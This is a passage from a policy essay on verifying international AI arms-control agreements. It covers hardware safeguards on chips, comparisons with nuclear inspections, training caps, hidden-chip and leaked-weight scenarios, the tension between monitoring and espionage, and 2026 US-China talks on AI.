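Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and building the safeguards into the hardware. One design, called FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. It would check how people used the chip and could report, for example, that a training run had stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else about it. Gomes suggests beginning with three rules:

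- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only as registered copies, so that nobody can secretly duplicate them.
- Chips check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their abilities if they don't.

The third rule doesn't need a permanent internet connection. A military base could receive licence renewals for its chips by physical delivery, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down.

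The advantage of such a chip is that its rules would apply wherever it went, even after a smuggler had sold it. Gomes also argues that manufacturers would accept the idea if it let them sell to more countries. For countries with few data centres, a monitored chip would be better than no chip. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, worries that limits on open weights would leave such countries dependent on foreign cloud companies.

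The second rule matters most for copied weights, and it is the least developed. To enforce it, a chip would have to recognise a protected model even after someone had quantized, fine-tuned or rearranged it. Gomes relies on experiments with secure enclaves, protected areas inside a processor that other software can't read. In one experiment, researchers moved a running program safely from one machine to another in 0.7 seconds, but they tested programs with no more than 16 KB of stored data. Two terabytes of weights are more than 100 million times larger. Most existing enclaves are in ordinary processors, which run AI models about 12 times slower on average than graphics processors. Gomes says the three rules don't restrict how anyone deploys a model. That claim is hard to reconcile with a rule that ties the most capable models to registered copies.

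Gomes sees adoption as a bigger obstacle than the technology and compares it to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which governments tolerated a transition of several years. Fast growth in computing power would help. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and every new chip had the safeguards, chips without them would make up about 40 percent of the world's computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. Anyone planning a very large training run would soon have to use the new chips. But the old chips would keep working, and someone with a leaked model would need only 26 of them.

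## Can an arms control agreement be verified when copies can be hidden?

Inspectors could check some limits on AI roughly as well as they check limits on nuclear weapons, if breaking the limit takes thousands of chips. But they could not confirm that a state has given up a model, because one hidden copy of the weights is enough to replace every copy the state destroyed.

### What nuclear inspectors look for

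Baker divides nuclear agreements into three groups, all of which cover something physical that inspectors can look for. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the IAEA keeps track of their uranium and plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their missiles, bombers and warheads, and each side counted the other's by satellite and, under some treaties, in person. The test bans forbid nuclear explosions, which a network of 300 sensor stations can detect from the waves and airborne particles they produce.

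Much of the work of arms inspection is simple. Inspectors measure missiles with tape measures, read serial numbers, and tip cans of nuclear material to test their weight. At three missile assembly plants, teams of 30 American or Soviet monitors lived next to the site but did not go in. They watched the perimeter and examined anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, but states have seriously tried to cheat under it at most a few times. The failures at undeclared sites, such as Iraq's, happened under earlier, weaker systems.

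Most of these methods depend on the size, weight or radiation of an object, so they don't work on a file.

| Nuclear method | Why it works | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of material | Removing some leaves a shortfall | None, because copying leaves no shortfall |
| Monitors at factory gates | A missile is too big to smuggle out | Limits on outgoing data, which don't stop a pocket-sized drive |
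| Seals and cameras | They show that nobody has touched the material | They protect one copy but can't reveal earlier ones |
| Swabs for stray particles | Nuclear material leaves traces in a building | None that a careful holder can't erase |
| Satellites and test sensors | Silos and explosions are detectable from a distance | Large data centres only |
| Monitoring of purchases | A weapons programme needs unusual equipment | Chips, but not the file |
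| Informants | People know what their employers are doing | The same |

Short-notice inspections also lose much of their value. A state can hardly clear out a hall of centrifuges with a few hours' warning, but it can unplug a drive in seconds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also points out that nuclear experts can independently check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but there is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will be harmful before it does harm.

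Cross-checking documents is easier to adapt to AI. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency noted the discrepancy in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. An inspector could similarly compare an AI developer's list of copies of its model weights with its backup logs and storage purchases.

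### Five possible rules

Suppose two rival states each have a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, with weights that fill 2 TB. They could agree on several limits.

If an agreement bans both states from possessing a model, each has to declare every copy, including backups and derivatives, and then destroy them all. Inspectors can watch technicians wipe the drives, search the servers at declared sites and compare any suspicious file with the original. But they can't rule out an undeclared copy on a drive in a safe. A state that hides one copy keeps the model's full capability after its honest rival has given it up. A state that expects its rival to cheat would therefore be foolish to sign.

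A ban on transfers, for example to allies or armed groups, lets both states keep their models. Each declares which organisations hold the weights, where they are stored, and which network connections lead out. Inspectors can seal the storage and monitor outgoing data, much as monitors watched the gates at the missile plants. But a copy made before the inspectors arrived can be sent from any office with an internet connection. If the recipient later publishes the model, comparing the weights may show where it came from but not who passed it on, so the sender can blame hackers. A treaty could avoid that dispute by holding each state responsible for any leak of its weights, deliberate or not, though a state that had protected them well would resent being blamed for a theft.

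A cap on training is much easier to check. If two states agree not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, each declares its chips, data centres and larger training runs. A run of that size normally occupies thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can see the building and its power supply and ask for the chips' records. A hidden copy of an older model doesn't break this rule, because storing or running a model isn't training, but it can still defeat the rule's purpose. If the older model is already dangerous, its holder can keep using it, and can improve it by fine-tuning or train another model on its answers while staying well below the cap. Training methods also improve, so a run that respects the cap may eventually produce a model that the cap was supposed to prevent, as Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026).

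Instead of banning possession of the model, the states could limit how widely anyone uses it, for example to 1,000 conversations at a time until outsiders have tested it. They would declare the data centres that run the model and the number of chips assigned to it. Inspectors could count the chips, measure their power use, and repeat some of the calculations to check that the declared model produced the answers. Someone with a hidden copy would also need hidden chips to run it, and 10,000 simultaneous conversations take about 2,000 chips. A single hidden copy therefore undermines a limit on use less than it undermines a ban on possession.

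The bigger worry with a deployment limit is that a state could suddenly abandon it and load the model onto its declared chips within minutes. Research on deployment limits is also less advanced. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work, though it suggests that chips might one day need licences that detect forbidden code.

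The last possibility is a ban on one military use, such as letting a model launch an attack without human approval. A hidden copy hardly matters for this rule, because an army can break it with a copy it holds openly. The states could declare their procedures and the systems in which they use AI, and inspectors could read the manuals and attend exercises. But the same weights can summarise reports or select targets, depending on the software around the model and the officers' orders, both of which can change as soon as the inspectors leave. Daley cites a comparison with biotechnology, where one fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

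### Shavit's plan for checking training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to verify limits on training without showing inspectors the model or the data. It works as follows:

1. Countries that produce chips keep track of where each one goes, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.
2. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever weights are in the chip's memory.
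3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer matches each snapshot on them to a training record.
5. The two sides check together that training according to the record would have produced that snapshot.

The developer gives the inspectors hashes of the snapshots and records instead of the files. A snapshot with no matching record is a sign of cheating, and so is a record that shows more training than the rules allow. Shavit intends the method to support other rules, such as a ban on training on code that exploits security flaws.

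Random selection keeps the work manageable. If a fraction $f$ of a state's chips took part in a forbidden run and each saved at least one snapshot, the chance that a sample of $n$ chips includes one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1 percent of a state's chips are involved in a violation, inspecting a random sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. That holds whether the state owns 100,000 chips or a million.

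But the formula applies only to chips on the list, since inspectors can't select a chip they don't know about. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. These chips should matter less as newer ones get faster. Until then, the unlisted chips determine how large a training run can be without risk of detection.

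Shavit's plan doesn't cover weights that already exist. Shavit says that once a model has been trained in violation of an agreement, its weights can be "copied undetectably" and run on consumer hardware. Snapshots might sometimes reveal that a declared chip was running a forbidden model, but storing the weights at a different precision would change their hash. Shavit defends the focus on training partly on ethical grounds, because enforcing rules on every use of a model would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

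### Several layers of checks, and more access

A plan that relies mainly on firmware could fail if one state's engineers found a way to falsify the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore sets out six layers of verification, for both large-scale training and large-scale deployment. One layer is on the chip, while the others use separate equipment or people. The mechanisms it covers include:

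- network taps, which record the data that passes between machines
- partial re-execution, in which inspectors repeat part of a declared job and compare the results
- analog sensors, which use physical signals such as power consumption to estimate how much computing is going on
- programmes that encourage whistleblowers

Several imperfect checks can be strong in combination. If six layers of verification each had a 50 percent chance of noticing a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that all six would miss it is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 percent. At an undeclared site, however, the layers fail together because nobody has installed taps or sensors there, so detection depends on a whistleblower or other intelligence. Finding a copy of the weights on a drive also depends on these sources, because a stored copy does no computing for a sensor to measure.

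Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical methods don't exist yet, but argue that greater access can often make up for this. If chips can't produce a trustworthy record, for example, inspectors can visit the data centre and examine the equipment themselves. That seems right for known data centres, and it means states wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of chips before agreeing on anything. Access helps less with hidden installations, because inspectors first need a reason to look in a particular place. Nuclear inspectors with the right to visit nearly any location have the same problem and often rely on tips from intelligence agencies.

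Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large-scale AI training would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, if people can't evade the rules with ordinary consumer chips. Baker considers only training that needs large numbers of specialised chips. These proposals are a reasonable basis for verifying a cap on training or a limit on mass use, but they would help very little in verifying a ban on possession.

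### A thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state signs a cap on training and hides 1,000 chips from the inspectors, each with 80 GB of memory and each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. Together they can do $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. To train a model with $10^{26}$ operations, they need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{17}} = 2.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 7.9\ \text{years}.$$

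The same chips have 80,000 GB of memory, so they can hold up to

$$\frac{80{,}000}{2{,}000} = 40$$

copies of the 2 TB model, or slightly fewer once conversations take up some of the memory.

A state that wanted to finish the secret training run in six months would have to hide far more hardware than one that only wanted to use an existing model. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

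| | Train with $10^{26}$ operations in six months | Run one existing copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 16,000 | 26 |
| Power | About 22 megawatts | About 36 kilowatts |
| Time until the model is usable | Six months | Minutes |

Drawing 22 megawatts requires an industrial power connection, which an intelligence agency has a fair chance of noticing. Many office buildings could supply 36 kilowatts, which is roughly what a dozen electric kettles use.

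The cheating state would probably need less than eight years, because training methods improve. If the number of operations needed halved every year, the state would finish soonest by waiting about two and a half years and then training for a little under a year and a half, for a total of just under four years. So a cap that tolerates 1,000 hidden chips can delay the state by several years, but inspectors would have to lower the threshold as methods improved.

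### Why an earlier leak does more damage

Now suppose the state has no secret training project, but somebody stole the 2 TB model from its rival a month before the treaty took effect. If that model already has the ability the treaty covers, the leak does more damage than hidden training would have.

A stolen model is harder for inspectors to catch than a secret training run, partly because it works on the first day of the treaty. Inspectors have years to discover a secret training run, and if they stop it before the end, the state has at best a half-trained model. A state with a stolen model doesn't have to train anything, so even perfect records of every training run would show nothing wrong.

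Copying also increases the number of possible violators. Only a state or a very large company could hide the chips needed to train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. But anyone with the stolen file and 26 chips can run the model, including groups that never signed the treaty, and can pass the file on. Seizing a secret training site ends that project, but other copies of a stolen model may still be in circulation after one is seized.

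Finally, the leak makes honest declarations unreliable. The state that developed the model may list every copy it knows about without realising that a thief has another. Its rival may truthfully say that it has none and not be believed. Each government then has reason to prepare for the possibility that the other has a hidden copy, which is the suspicion that verification is supposed to reduce. A secret theft gives one side an advantage that the other cannot confirm, whereas everyone knows that everyone has access to weights on a public website.

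This reasoning doesn't apply if the states mainly fear models that nobody has built yet. Apart from what fine-tuning adds, a leaked model is no more capable than it was when somebody copied it, while secret training could produce a much stronger one. A cap on training would still be useful after a leak because it would delay those stronger models. For abilities that already exist, however, the security of the weights before the treaty matters more than the quality of inspections afterwards.

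### Does better monitoring also mean better spying?

Even for training, states may refuse the monitoring that would work best. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as a warning. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but on-site inspections could also be used for espionage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides eventually agreed to a treaty that didn't ban underground tests.

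Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they were doing. From this, inspectors would also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, which facilities do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. With better AI analysis, a rival can infer even more from the same records, including old ones it has stored.

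The resulting conflict can escalate. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the treaty in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter inspections, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

Inspections meant to prevent the spread of weights could give spies another way to steal them. A compromised inspection device connected to a server could copy the entire model, whereas a nuclear inspector who takes a sample of uranium removes only a tiny part of the stock.

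Part of the answer is a technical property that Daley calls filterability. A filterable verification system separates the fact inspectors need from everything else and lets the inspected state check what they collected. Shavit's use of hashes is an example. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long, so a state could limit inspectors to taking away a few kilobytes, too little to hide a useful part of a 2 TB file. Daley mentions recent experiments that reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that such methods would work against a hostile state.

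Baker is more optimistic, because states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers also shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspected states could escort the inspectors and check their equipment. Baker adds that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones, so governments had time to learn which intrusions they could tolerate. This is a fair reply to the claim that monitoring is politically impossible. But a laboratory's methods lose much of their value once a competitor knows them, whereas a missile base remains just as useful after a rival learns its location.

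Daley also suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, so that they argue from shared results. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. Testing could show how large a secret training run a monitoring system would miss, but governments would still have to decide what size they could accept.

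Violations must be detected faster than under most nuclear agreements because models can be copied. If inspectors discover a forbidden model after its developer has trained and copied it, the other side learns of the violation too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps. Shavit's random inspections would be too slow if they came only every few months.

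The leading state may not want an arms control agreement. If it expects a small lead to become a lasting advantage, it gains more from secrecy than from warnings about its rival. Daley's agreement works only if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects to win outright.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks haven't yet reached limits on models or training. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to a new round of talks about AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that such talks would give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's negotiators presumably know this, which gives them the same reason for caution that Daley describes.

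The first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September, as part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

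On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that China calls the talks a dialogue on AI. Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

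The AI incident channel planned by the US and China will need rules. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. His example was an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Another analyst suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A theft of weights would be an equally good reason to use the channel, because the other government could prepare for attacks with the stolen model, though the theft would be embarrassing to admit to a rival.

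Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for a later treaty, because a rule about dangerous models requires an agreed way to identify them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*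 (2026) is more general. It says Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. They also still have to decide which operations count as major. Such a rule is about as hard to inspect as any AI rule could be. It may still help if each side believes that letting a machine make these decisions would put itself in danger, because a state has little reason to cheat on a promise that serves its own interests. A cap on training would be easier to verify, but both countries would have to give up far more. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

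Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September summit's results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but it isn't clear whether it went ahead. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
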